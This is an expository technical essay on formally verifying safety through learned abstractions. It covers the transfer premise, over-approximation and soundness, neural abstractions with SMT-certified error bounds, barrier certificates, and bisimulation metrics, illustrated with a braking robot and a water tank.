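# Safety Verification Through Learned Abstractions: What Can Be Certified, and Who Checks the Abstraction

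## What an abstraction does in a safety argument

Safety verification is the attempt to prove that a system never reaches a state its designers have declared unsafe, such as a program crashing, an aircraft flying too close to another, or a robot hitting a wall. Unlike testing, it aims to cover every way the system can behave. Real systems have too many states to check one by one, so a verifier (the person or program doing the proving) usually works on an *abstraction*, which is a simpler model of the system together with a map that links the system's states to the model's states.

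For decades people wrote abstractions by hand or derived them from a program's text, and researchers now also train them. A *learned abstraction* is one whose model or map is fitted to data. Examples include a neural network that imitates the physics of a vehicle, a "world model" that predicts a robot's next camera image, and a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a short list of items. Training produces abstractions of systems for which nobody can write down equations, but it also removes the usual reason for believing that the abstraction matches the system.

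### The two premises

Suppose a robot drives toward a wall at constant speed. It needs 1 m to stop on a dry floor and 3 m on a wet one, and it is safe if it stops by the time it reaches the wall. The system's full state includes the distance to the wall and the condition of the floor, but the abstraction keeps only the distance.

An engineer records a few hundred stops by a robot, all on dry floors, and fits a model in which the robot stops within 1 m once it brakes. To be careful, she doubles the figure and programs the robot to brake 2 m from a wall. A verifier can correctly prove that the robot in the model always stops at least 1 m from the wall, but the real robot hits the wall on the first wet floor because it needs more than 2 m to stop there.

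Her argument needed two premises. The verifier proved the first, that the abstract model is safe. The second, the *transfer premise*, is that whatever holds of the model also holds of the robot, and here it is false. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, write the same structure as a formal proof rule. To show that a large neural network has no unsafe output, their method proves that a smaller abstract network has none, and separately that if the smaller network has none, neither does the large one. They note that the rule is just modus ponens. They spell it out because existing tools could produce a checkable proof about a network but not about the step from the abstract network to the original.

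The transfer premise can include a margin. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a method in which the verifier checks the abstract model against a version of the safety property adjusted for the distance between model and system. If the engineer had known that her 1 m figure could be off by up to 2 m, she would have asked for 3 m of room, and the robot would have been safe.

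### Over-approximation, soundness and completeness

A model can soundly leave out the floor by treating every floor as possibly wet. In this model, a braking robot stops after 1 m to 3 m. The model allows every stop the real robot can make and some it cannot, such as a 3 m stop on a dry floor. An abstraction that allows every behavior of the system, and perhaps more, is an *over-approximation*. If the robot never hits the wall in the model, the real robot never hits it either. The rule "brake at 2 m" fails in this model, and "brake at 3 m" passes.

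Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, give the standard definition for systems with finitely many states. Let *h* be the map from the system's states to the model's states. The model must meet two conditions:

- if the system can start in state *s*, the model can start in *h(s)*;
- if the system can move from *s* to *t*, the model can move from *h(s)* to *h(t)*.

Computer scientists call such a relation a simulation, because the model can match every move of the system. Applying *h* to each state of a real trajectory gives a trajectory that the model allows. A real crash would therefore also appear in the model, as long as *h* does not map crashed and safe states to the same model state. The 1 m model violates the condition on moves because a robot braking on a wet floor is still rolling after 1 m, and the model has no such move.

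A verifier or an abstraction is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe system safe. A verifier is *complete* if it can prove that every safe system is safe. Over-approximation ensures soundness but usually sacrifices completeness. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, illustrates the loss with a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. The abstraction merges green and yellow into one state, "go". The real light always returns to red, but the abstract one can stay in "go" forever, because the real step from green to yellow has become a step from "go" to "go". The verifier then reports a spurious counterexample, which is a failure that the real light cannot produce. The same problem arises for the robot in a warehouse where the floor is never wet. Braking at 2 m is safe there, but the cautious model still predicts a crash. The remedy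 in both cases is to restore some of the discarded detail.

Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a verifier that rejects every system is sound. Over-approximation also preserves only some kinds of property. Clarke, Grumberg and Long prove that statements about all possible executions, such as "the robot never hits the wall", hold for the real system if they hold for the model. A statement that some execution exists, such as "the robot can reach its charger", may be true of the model only because the model includes behavior that the real robot lacks.

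### Faithfulness

People often defend a learned model by saying how well it matches the system. A model is *faithful* if it matches the system in a stated respect, and it matters which respect is stated. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which treats explanations of neural networks as simplified stand-ins for them, requires anyone judging an explanation to first fix which questions it should answer and how often each comes up, which explanations are admissible, and how to measure the error in an answer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) likewise treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, with the right measure depending on the use.

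A common demand is that the model match the system under interventions as well as in ordinary operation. For neural networks, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) points to interchange interventions, in which researchers copy an internal value from one run of the network into another and check whether the output changes as the simpler model predicts. For the robot, an intervention could be wetting the floor, which makes the 1 m model fail even though it is accurate on a dry floor.

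Neither faithfulness nor soundness guarantees the other. A model on which every stop takes 3 m is off by 2 m on each dry floor, but the braking rule derived from it is safe. The 1 m model predicts the recorded stops perfectly, but its rule leads to a crash. Matching behavior also does not establish matching structure. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that two models can both track a phenomenon everywhere while differing inside, because many mechanisms can produce the same pattern of behavior. This hardly matters for the braking rule, which depends only on the stopping distance, but it matters a great deal for a safety argument about what goes on inside a network.

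### Where classical abstractions get the transfer premise

In the classical theory of abstract interpretation, the transfer premise comes from how the designer builds the abstraction. *Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 1996) contrasts two methods. In the empirical method, the designer invents an abstract model by intuition and must then prove that it stands in the right relation to every program. In the constructive method, the designer starts from the exact meaning of the programming language, chooses what to discard, and derives the abstract meaning by algebra, one language construct at a time. Each step may add behaviors but never remove them, so the result is what Cousot calls "sound, by construction" and needs no later check. If no step adds behaviors, the abstraction is also complete in Cousot's sense, meaning that it loses only what the designer chose to discard.

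For example, an analysis might keep only the signs of numbers. The signs of two factors determine the sign of their product, but a positive number plus a negative one can have any sign, so the addition rule returns "any sign" in that case. Once somebody has proved the rules, they hold for every program. The method of Clarke, Grumberg and Long has the same advantage. It builds the abstract model directly from the program's text, so nobody needs to compare the model with the original afterwards.

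The system being verified can itself be learned. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, shrink a trained network by merging its neurons. They first split the neurons into four classes, according to the sign of their outgoing weights and whether raising a neuron's value raises or lowers the final output. Merging only within a class guarantees that the smaller network's output is at least as high as the original's on every input, so if the smaller network's output never exceeds a danger threshold, neither does the original's. Fixed rules, rather than training, produce the abstraction from the learned network's weights.

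All these constructions start from a complete description of the system, such as a program text or a table of weights. We have no such description of a robot on a real floor, and training also works differently. It usually adjusts a model until its total error on a finite set of samples is small. This doesn't push the model toward over-approximation, because training typically penalizes overestimating the braking distance by half a meter as much as underestimating it by half a meter, and it doesn't count errors on floors that nobody sampled.

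A learned abstraction therefore puts the verifier back in the situation Cousot called empirical, where the candidate comes first and the proof, if there is one, comes afterwards. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) describes a system that automatically generates rules for analyzing neural networks. Some candidates are unsound, so a separate verifier checks each one. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) builds an abstraction on top of a trained compression network and proves a separate theorem that the abstraction is sound, meaning that every trajectory of the system has a path in the abstraction that stays matched to it.

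### Encoders, latents and fibers

In many learned abstractions, the map is a trained network called an *encoder*. It turns a state or an observation into a compressed representation called a *latent*. In the braking example, the encoder discards the floor's condition, and the latent is the distance to the wall. The set of all states that share a latent is a *fiber*. The fiber over "2 m" contains the states in which the robot is 2 m from the wall, whether the floor is dry or wet.

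Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, state what a safety certificate must satisfy when it depends on the latent alone. Let *h(x)* measure how safe state *x* really is, with negative values meaning unsafe. A certificate φ assigns one number to each latent *z*, and that number may not exceed the lowest *h* among the reachable states on the fiber:

φ(*z*) ≤ inf { *h(x)* : *x* reachable, *x* on the fiber over *z* }

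For the robot, let *h* be the distance left when braking starts minus the distance needed to brake.

| Distance left when braking starts | *h* on a dry floor | *h* on a wet floor | Highest value φ may take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0 m | −2 m | −2 m |
| 2 m | +1 m | −1 m | −1 m |
| 3 m | +2 m | 0 m | 0 m |

The certificate first reaches zero at 3 m, which is the cautious rule again. The engineer's rule corresponds to reading only the dry column.

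A better model of the latent would not have helped her. The distance shrinks at the same rate on wet and dry floors until the robot brakes, so a model that predicts the next distance reading can be exactly right on both. Mootz and colleagues construct a more extreme system, in which the latent model has no error and every latent signal indicates safety while the physical state becomes arbitrarily unsafe.

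### Three kinds of warrant

The strongest evidence for the transfer premise of a learned abstraction is a *worst-case bound*, a limit on the error that holds at every state of a stated region. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) train a network *N* to imitate known equations of motion *f*. A solver then either proves that the two differ by at most ε everywhere in the region or returns a state where they differ by more, which is added to the training data. Their abstract model is *N* plus any disturbance up to ε, so it includes every trajectory of the original equations that stays in the region. The corresponding claim for the robot is that no floor in the building requires more than 3 m. If the stated region contains only dry and wet floors, the claim would not cover an oily floor.

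An *average-case bound* limits the expected error, or the probability of failure, under a stated distribution of situations, with a given confidence level. If the engineer draws 300 stops independently from the floors the robot will actually meet and sees no crash, she can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 stop in 100 ends in a crash, because a higher rate would produce 300 clean stops less than 5% of the time. This guarantee still allows a crash on every wet floor. If 1 stop in 200 happens on a wet floor and all of those stops end in a crash, her statement is true, and a sample of 300 will contain no wet floor about 22% of the time.

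Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, apply this kind of reasoning to systems that steer by camera. From recorded runs they estimate intervals for the probabilities of the system's moves, wide enough to contain the true behavior with a chosen confidence. They call the resulting model a "statistically sound abstraction", and a model checker computes the worst probability of failure that the intervals permit. Such bounds can require a lot of data. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), the required sample grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes four times as many examples. The calculation also assumes independent samples, and a robot's successive stops on one wet floor are not independent.

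The weakest warrant is a *test score with no bound*, where the model did well on some held-out examples but nobody has shown what follows for other cases. The same data might support an average-case bound, but that would take a defensible account of how the examples were sampled and a calculation that uses it. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) finds that researchers judge learned world models mainly by such scores, which measure the accuracy of their predictions, the reward they lead to, or how realistic their images look. It adds that no accepted method gives a neural model of dynamics the advance error certificate that older linear models had. Neural abstractions partly provide one, but only where the true equations are available to check against. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a failed search for a counterexample does not prove that none exists. A tester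 could try 10,000 starting positions on a dry floor without seeing the robot crash, and it might still crash from an untried position or on a wet floor.

### The regress

Each of these warrants depends on a model, a dataset or a verifier, which may also need checking. That check may rest on another learned part, so learned abstractions bring a regress into a safety argument.

The solver in *Neural Abstractions* compares a network with equations, not with a physical machine, so someone still has to check that the equations describe the machine. Smith (1985) makes the general point in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof of correctness shows that a program agrees with a specification, and that people write both in terms of the same model of the world. In October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked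 up the rising moon, which the designers had not included in their model. Smith saw no reason to think that a correctness proof would have exposed the problem. A simulation might have missed it too, since simulations are also built from models.

Datasets raise the same difficulty. The engineer might train an image classifier to check that her recordings include wet floors. Her transfer premise then depends on the classifier's error rate, which is measured on images that a person or another system had to label. Even if the premise holds in the original environment, it has to be checked again when the environment changes. Peper and colleagues do this by collecting fresh data in the new environment and computing the probability that the environment still falls within their original intervals, which requires a prior belief. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*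 (2026) proposes that an agent continually update its estimates of abstraction error as it learns, with the verifier changing alongside the model. This keeps the estimates current but makes the verifier less independent of the model it checks.

Finally, verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Elboher, Isac and colleagues cite this as a reason for having verifiers produce proofs that a separate program can check. The separate program could have bugs too, so people eventually have to accept something on other grounds, such as a proof checker being small enough to read in full or a program having a long record of reliable use. Smith observed that people mostly accept programs because of such a record, and that the missile-defense software then planned in the United States would never acquire one if, as people hoped, it was never used.

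## Checking a learned abstraction at every state

The worst-case bound that Abate and colleagues prove in *Neural Abstractions* requires the system's equations. Training a network to imitate known equations is still useful because the equations can be too awkward for verification tools, while a suitable network breaks down into simple pieces that the tools handle well.

Abate and colleagues consider a system whose state *x* changes at the rate

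d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *d*, with ‖*d*‖ ≤ δ

Here *f* is a known function, and *d* is a disturbance, such as wind, that can take any value up to size δ at any moment. The engineer chooses a bounded region *X* for the analysis and marks some states in it as initial and others as bad. The system is safe if no trajectory from an initial state reaches a bad state within a chosen time.

One of their test systems is a water tank with a constant inflow and an outflow that rises with the square root of the level *x*, so that d*x*/d*t* = 1.5 − √*x*, with no disturbance. The level starts between 0 and 0.01 and must stay below 2 for 2 units of time. Many tools cannot handle this system because they require *f* to be Lipschitz, meaning that its values at two states differ by at most some constant *L* times the distance between the states. No such constant exists here because the slope of √*x* is infinite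 when the tank is empty.

### Training and checking in a loop

The method alternates between a learner and a certifier. The learner draws sample states from *X*, computes *f* at each, and adjusts a network *N* to reduce its total error on the samples. The certifier then checks whether the network meets this condition:

‖*f*(*x*) − *N*(*x*)‖ ≤ ε − δ for every *x* in *X*

The number ε is the error bound of the final abstraction. The certifier is an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values of the variables satisfy a logical formula. Abate and colleagues use the solver dReal, which accepts formulas containing roots, sines and exponentials, to search for a state that violates the condition. If dReal finds one, the learner adds that state and some nearby points to its samples and trains again. If dReal proves that none exists, the condition holds throughout *X*, including at the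 infinitely many states that the learner never sampled.

Computer scientists call this loop *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*. A counterexample here is a single state at which the network is too inaccurate, whereas in the traffic light example it was a run of the abstract model.

For the tank, even a network with two neurons can meet the condition with ε = 0.1:

*N*(*x*) = 1.4 − 1.5 · max(0, *x*) + max(0, *x* − 0.4)

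Between levels 0 and 2, the network's output differs from 1.5 − √*x* by at most 0.1. The difference is largest when the tank is empty, where the network gives 1.4 instead of 1.5.

### Why the abstraction covers every true trajectory

The abstraction consists of the network plus any disturbance up to ε:

d*x*/d*t* = *N*(*x*) + *d*′, with ‖*d*′‖ ≤ ε

Abate and colleagues prove that every trajectory of the true system in *X* is also a trajectory of this model. The proof is short:

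1. At any moment, a true trajectory at state *x* moves at the rate *f*(*x*) + *d*, with ‖*d*‖ ≤ δ.
2. Let *d*′ be the difference between this rate and the network's output, so *d*′ = *f*(*x*) + *d* − *N*(*x*).
3. The size of *d*′ is at most ‖*f*(*x*) − *N*(*x*)‖ + ‖*d*‖, which is at most (ε − δ) + δ = ε.
4. The trajectory therefore moves at the rate *N*(*x*) + *d*′ with a disturbance that the model allows.

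If the abstraction over-approximates the system and never reaches a bad state, the system never reaches one either. Training alone does not produce an over-approximation, so the engineer adds a disturbance to the abstraction as large as the certified error bound. The proof does not use a derivative of *f*, so it works for the tank.

The abstract tank fills at a rate of at most *N*(*x*) + 0.1. Starting from 0.01, its level can reach about 1.42 after 2 units of time, compared with about 1.30 in the real tank. This proves that the real tank stays below 2 during that time. Over 5 units, the abstraction is too loose, because its level can reach 2 after about 4.7 units, while the real tank takes about 5.7. The verifier would therefore report a spurious overflow, which a network with a smaller ε could remove.

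### From a network to a set of reachable states

The tank is easy to follow by hand because it has one variable and one fastest trajectory. With more variables, a verifier has to compute the whole set of states that the abstraction can reach. Abate and colleagues make this easier by using ReLU neurons, which output max(0, *z*) for an input *z*. Each neuron is either off, with output zero, or on, with output equal to its input. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network is a linear function plus a constant. In the tank network, the second neuron switches on at level 0.4, so the rate is 1.4 − 1.5*x* below that level and 1 − 0.5*x* above it.

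With several variables, each on-off pattern applies in its own flat-sided region. Abate and colleagues turn the regions into a *hybrid automaton*, a machine with finitely many modes, each with its own equation of motion of the form d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *b* + *d*′. The machine can switch between modes whose regions touch. To save time, their program allows a switch even where two regions share only a corner. The extra switches can only add behaviors, so the model remains sound.

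A network with *H* neurons has 2^*H* on-off patterns, but most of them do not occur at any state in *X*. The program finds the patterns that do occur by fixing one neuron at a time and dropping a branch as soon as no state in *X* fits it. SpaceEx, an existing tool for automata of this kind, then computes an over-approximation of the reachable states.

Abate and colleagues compared the whole procedure with Flow\*, a mature tool that approximates the equations with polynomials built from their derivatives. Times are in seconds, and the last column shows how much of the total was spent checking the error bound.

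| System | Variables | Flow\* | Neural abstraction | Checking the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | Safe, 1.3 | Safe, 215 | 194 |
| Steam governor | 3 | Safe, 62 | Safe, 219 | 177 |
| Exponential | 2 | Failed, 1,034 | Safe, 308 | 278 |
| Water tank | 1 | No result | Safe, 49 | under 0.01 |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 2 | No result | Safe, 19 | 0.5 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 2 | No result | Safe, 59 | 15 |

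Flow\* was much faster on the first two systems. On the third, which nests a sine around an exponential, its error estimates blew up before the end of the time horizon. It could not handle the last three because their derivatives are infinite at some states. These results therefore support neural abstractions for the range of systems they can handle, not for their speed.

For the three smooth systems, checking the error bound (the transfer premise) took between 80% and 90% of the time. Proving the abstract model safe never took more than 5.5 seconds.

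The networks also used their pieces more efficiently than an older method, which cuts the region into equal triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and fits a linear function on each. For the jet engine, the older method needs 128 pieces to guarantee an error of 0.083, while networks with an average of 61 pieces achieved 0.058, because training also adjusts where the cuts fall. The older method can reach any accuracy with enough pieces, but SpaceEx could not process so many. Training is less predictable than the older method. On the exponential system, networks with 10 neurons reached an error of 0.5 within the five-minute limit in only half of the runs, though larger networks nearly always did.

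### How a certified error grows with time

The bound ε limits the error in the system's rate of change. The resulting error in its position can be much larger, because small differences accumulate and may cause further differences.

Suppose that a true trajectory and a trajectory of the network, without its added disturbance, start at the same state and both stay in *X*. Let *g* be the distance between them, and let *L* be a Lipschitz constant of either *f* or *N*. Their rates can differ by up to *Lg* because the trajectories are at different states, and by up to ε more because the network is imperfect. The distance therefore grows at a rate of at most *Lg* + ε, which gives

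*g*(*T*) ≤ (ε/*L*)(e^(*LT*) − 1)

With ε = 0.01 and *L* = 1, the limit is about 0.017 after 1 unit of time, 1.47 after 5 units and 220 after 10. The abstraction's added disturbance can push some of its trajectories further away, to as much as twice this limit from the true one. Cutting ε to a tenth extends the usable time by only about 2.3 units when *L* = 1.

This growth doesn't make the abstraction unsound, since its reachable set still contains every true trajectory. However, the set may grow until it includes a bad state, and the verifier then can't prove the system safe. The formula gives the worst case, and the gap is far smaller in some systems. For the two-neuron tank network, *L* is 1.5, and the doubled formula allows a gap of about 2.5 after 2 units of time. The highest abstract level was only 0.12 above the real one, because a fuller tank drains faster, which shrinks any difference.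 In an unstable system, where differences grow over time, the gap can come close to the formula's limit.

### Precision against cost

A smaller error lets a verifier cover a longer time horizon before the reachable set becomes too large, but a more precise network can also be harder to analyze. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) compares three kinds of network: one with a constant output on each piece of the region, one with the linear pieces described above, and one that is a smooth curve built from sigmoid functions. The table gives their averages on the system Non-Lipschitz 2 for a time horizon of one second, with errors summed over the system's two variables.

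| Network | Certified error | Modes | Computing reachable states | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant pieces | 1.97 | 73 | 16 s | 33 s |
| Linear pieces | 0.12 | 24 | 4 s | 86 s |
| Smooth | 0.08 | 1 | 266 s | 368 s |

Constant pieces were quickest overall, but their error of 1.97 leaves little information about the motion, because neither variable of this system changes at a rate above 2. The large error also made computing the reachable states slower than with linear pieces. The smooth network was the most precise and the slowest. It is still useful because Flow\* can analyze it even when the original equations are not Lipschitz.

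The study also covered tanks with four and six variables. For the six-variable tank, networks with linear pieces took 426 seconds on average, and three runs hit the 30-minute limit. The certified error, summed over the six variables, was 1.30 in a region where each variable ranges from 0 to 1. The experiments computed reachable sets but didn't test them against bad states, so they don't show whether an abstraction this loose could prove anything useful.

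A single ε for the whole region must be at least as large as the network's largest error there, so Edwards and colleagues also certified a separate bound for each piece. On Non-Lipschitz 2, this cut the average error bound for networks with linear pieces from 0.14 to 0.07 and added only about two seconds of checking. SpaceEx then finished in 6 of 10 runs instead of 3.

### Faster checks

Since checking the bound took most of the time, later work replaced the solver. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, divide the region into boxes. In each box they replace *f* by a linear approximation and calculate how far *f* can stray from it. A tool made for verifying neural networks then compares *N* with the linear approximation, which is much easier than comparing it with *f*. There are three possible outcomes:

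- the tool proves that the error stays within ε, and the box is done;
- it finds a state where the error really exceeds ε;
- it finds a state that fails only because the linear approximation is crude, and the program splits the box and tries again.

They tested ten networks with three layers of 64 neurons each, much larger than those in the original experiments. Their method certified every one in under 95 seconds, including a model of a spacecraft with seven variables. dReal failed to finish eight of them within an hour. On the water tank, dReal took 459 seconds and the new method took 0.56, but the region tested starts at level 0.1, so it excludes the empty tank, where the slope is infinite.

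These experiments stop once the network is certified. A verifier would still have to compute which states the abstraction can reach, and larger networks usually have more pieces. The automata in the original experiments had at most 32 modes, and Abate and colleagues note that tools of this kind rarely handle models with more than about a hundred. If checking gets faster, the safety proof may therefore become the bottleneck.

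Another of their tests shows that a network with a low average error can still make large errors from some states. They trained a network to predict 50 future states of a simple two-variable system from its starting state. Its mean squared error on held-out data was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045. The check found two starting states from which the prediction was off by more than the tolerance of 0.1. Both were near a corner of the region, where training data are often sparse. The check certified 99.03% of the region by volume. This is not the probability that a prediction will be within tolerance, because a real system might spend most of its time in the remaining corner.

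A learned abstraction can also be checked against another network. Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with 4.2 million parameters on trajectories of the chaotic Lorenz system, then trained a second network with about 67,000 parameters to copy the first. Checking the copy against the original with a tolerance of 0.6 took 89 hours. Such a check bounds only the difference between the two networks, so if the large network had learned the Lorenz system badly, the small one could reproduce its mistakes and still pass.

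### Proofs without an abstraction

Researchers can also train a network to serve as part of the safety proof itself. A *barrier certificate* is a function *B* that assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions:

- *B* is zero or negative at every initial state;
- *B* is positive at every bad state;
- wherever *B* is zero, it decreases as the system moves.

A trajectory that starts with *B* at or below zero would have to cross zero to reach a bad state, and the third condition prevents this. For example, suppose the tank must never reach level 2.4. The function *B*(*x*) = *x* − 2.3 proves that it never will, because at level 2.3 water flows out slightly faster than it flows in. The proof holds for all time, with no accumulating error.

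When the function is a neural network, researchers call it a neural certificate. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* calls the combination of such a certificate and a rule stating what it must satisfy a *neural proof*. The same loop of training and checking produces it. Unlike with an abstraction, the conditions on *B* refer directly to *f*, so nobody has to show that *B* resembles the system, and the learned part adds no transfer premise. However, a certificate answers only one question, while an abstraction can be used for many.

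Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, built a tool that trains certificates for safety, stability and several combinations of the two. They ran it ten times on each benchmark, and on most it succeeded at least nine times. On the largest system, which had eight variables, it succeeded seven times. A failed run doesn't show that the system is unsafe, since the tool may have missed a certificate that exists. The loop of training and checking may also never end. The solver, dReal, always finds a counterexample if there is one, but it can report a false one when a condition holds only narrowly, and the learner then keeps training a network that was already valid.

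Checking certificates has run into the same bottleneck as checking abstractions, and the same remedy has helped. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) verifies certificates for systems that a controller can steer. Such a certificate must show that there is always a permitted control action that keeps the system safe. This condition involves the network's slope as well as its value, so the method calculates linear upper and lower bounds for both and splits the region wherever the bounds are too loose. It certified all six networks tested. The largest, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, took 145 seconds, while dReal ran out of time on it. Another network took 36 minutes and required about three million regions. *Neural Proofs*, from December 2025, still lists methods that scale to complex systems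 as an acute need.

### Known equations, bounded regions and few variables

All these methods assume that *f* describes the real system and that the solver introduces no errors of its own, such as rounding errors. The disturbance δ allows for some effects that the equations omit, but if an engineer sets δ too small because she never considered wet floors, no solver can detect the error.

The method of Mathiesen and colleagues needs only linear upper and lower bounds on *f* in each box, not the full equations. One way to get these bounds is to measure *f* at the center of the box, then add and subtract the box's radius times a Lipschitz constant. Measurements could then replace the equations, but somebody would still have to supply the constant. No finite set of measurements can establish it, because *f* might change sharply between them. Methods that estimate a guarantee from samples avoid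 assuming a Lipschitz constant in some cases, but their guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

The soundness theorem covers a trajectory only while it stays in the region *X*. If the abstraction can reach the edge of *X*, the real system might leave, pass through states that nobody checked, and re-enter *X* in a bad state. The verifier has to show that the abstraction stays inside *X*, or treat the edge as bad. It also has to show that the abstraction avoids any part of *X* that a check failed to certify, or treat that part as bad.

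The number of variables is the hardest limit to overcome. Suppose that each variable runs from −1 to 1, that *L* = 1, and that an engineer wants to determine *f* to within 0.1 from measurements. She needs boxes with a radius of 0.1, which means 10 along each axis, or 10 million for seven variables. Using the equations and splitting boxes only where necessary reduces this number considerably, which made it feasible to check the seven-variable spacecraft. A robot that steers by camera is harder to check, because even a gray image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 variables, and nobody has an equation for how they change.

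## Bisimulation metrics and their learned approximations

An encoder can shrink a camera image to a short latent, but this helps a safety argument only if states with similar latents behave alike. A *bisimulation metric* measures this similarity as a distance between states that is zero when their rewards and futures match. Researchers train encoders so that the distance between two latents approximates this metric. States that are close under the exact metric must have nearly the same long-term reward, but a learned distance doesn't automatically guarantee this.

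### Values and rewards

These metrics apply to a *Markov decision process*, which models a system that an agent steers one step at a time. In state *s*, the agent picks an action *a*, receives a reward *r(s, a)*, and moves to a next state with probabilities *P(s, a)* that depend only on *s* and *a*. A *policy* is a rule for picking actions. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected sum of all future rewards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step gives a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The optimal value *V*\* of a state is the highest value any policy achieves from it.

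Value can express safety if the rewards record accidents. Suppose a crash gives a reward of −1 and ends the run, and all other rewards are 0. The value of a state is then minus its crash risk, with later crashes counting for less. At γ = 0.9, a crash 50 steps ahead counts for only 0.005. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) extends the theory to total and average rewards, which avoid this discounting, though its bounds also concern exact metrics.

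### From exact bisimulation to a distance

Two states are *bisimilar* if every action gives the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. Merging bisimilar states therefore does not change any optimal value.

A small difference in transition probabilities can stop two states from being bisimilar, as *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) shows with a four-state example. In a numerical version of the example, states *u* and *v* repeat forever, with rewards of 0 and 1 per step. States *s* and *t* give no reward and lead to either *u* or *v*, with a probability of reaching *v* of 0.5 from *s* and 0.501 from *t*. At γ = 0.9, the values of *s* and *t* are 4.5 and 4.509, yet the two states are not bisimilar. Probabilities estimated from data are very unlikely to match exactly,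 as *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes. Slight numerical changes can also produce a vastly different grouping of states, according to *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012).

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance:

*d(s, t)* = max over *a* of [ |*r(s, a)* − *r(t, a)*| + γ · *W*(*P(s, a)*, *P(t, a)*) ]

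*W* is the *Wasserstein distance*, the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. In the example, *u* and *v* are 10 apart. Turning the future of *s* into that of *t* means moving 0.001 of probability from *u* to *v*, so *W* = 0.01 and *d(s, t)* = 0.009, which equals the difference between the values of *s* and *t*.

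The original paper weights the two terms so that no distance exceeds 1, for instance with weights 1 − γ and γ. The weights used here, 1 and γ, multiply those distances by 1/(1 − γ), which puts them on the same scale as values.

The formula is circular because *W* itself depends on *d*. It can be solved by setting every distance to zero and applying the formula repeatedly. Each round cuts the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. For example, suppose two states each loop back to themselves forever, with rewards of 1 and 0.9. At γ = 0.9, the first three rounds give distances of 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271, and the limit satisfies *d* = 0.1 + 0.9*d*, so *d* = 1. The states' values are 10 and 9, which also differ by 1.

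### Why the distance limits the gap in value

We can compute optimal values in rounds too, starting from zero. Suppose that after some round, no two states differ in value by more than their distance. In the next round, take any action in *s* and in *t*. The immediate rewards differ by |*r(s, a)* − *r(t, a)*|. To compare the futures, use the cheapest transport plan, which pairs each bit of probability after *s* with an equal bit after *t*. The values in each pair differ by at most the distance between the paired states, so the expected values differ by at most *W*. The two parts add up to no more than the formula for the new distance, and the claim survives another round. In the limit,

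|*V*\*(*s*) − *V*\*(*t*)| ≤ *d(s, t)*

*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) restates the bound in this form. The bound holds for every pair of states. It also implies that if an engineer groups states within ε of a central state, the value computed for the group differs from any member's value by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, this limit is 1.

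The exact metric, though, is slow to compute and requires the true transition probabilities. The running time that Ferns and colleagues give grows faster than the fourth power of the number of states, and they illustrated the method on a grid with 25 cells.

### Training an encoder to imitate the metric

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, introduced *deep bisimulation for control*, which scales the idea to images. It uses a variant called the on-policy metric, which compares only what the current policy does in each state and so avoids the maximum over actions. The agent records its experience, and the program draws pairs of moments *i* and *j* from the recording. For each pair, it adjusts the encoder to reduce

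( ‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖ − |*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ| − γ · *W*(*P̂*ᵢ, *P̂*ⱼ) )²

Here *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ are the latents, and *P̂*ᵢ and *P̂*ⱼ are the distributions of next latents that a second network predicts. The program trains the policy, the encoder and this predictor in turn. In simulated control tasks with natural videos playing in the background, these agents handled the distraction better than agents whose encoders learned to reconstruct the image.

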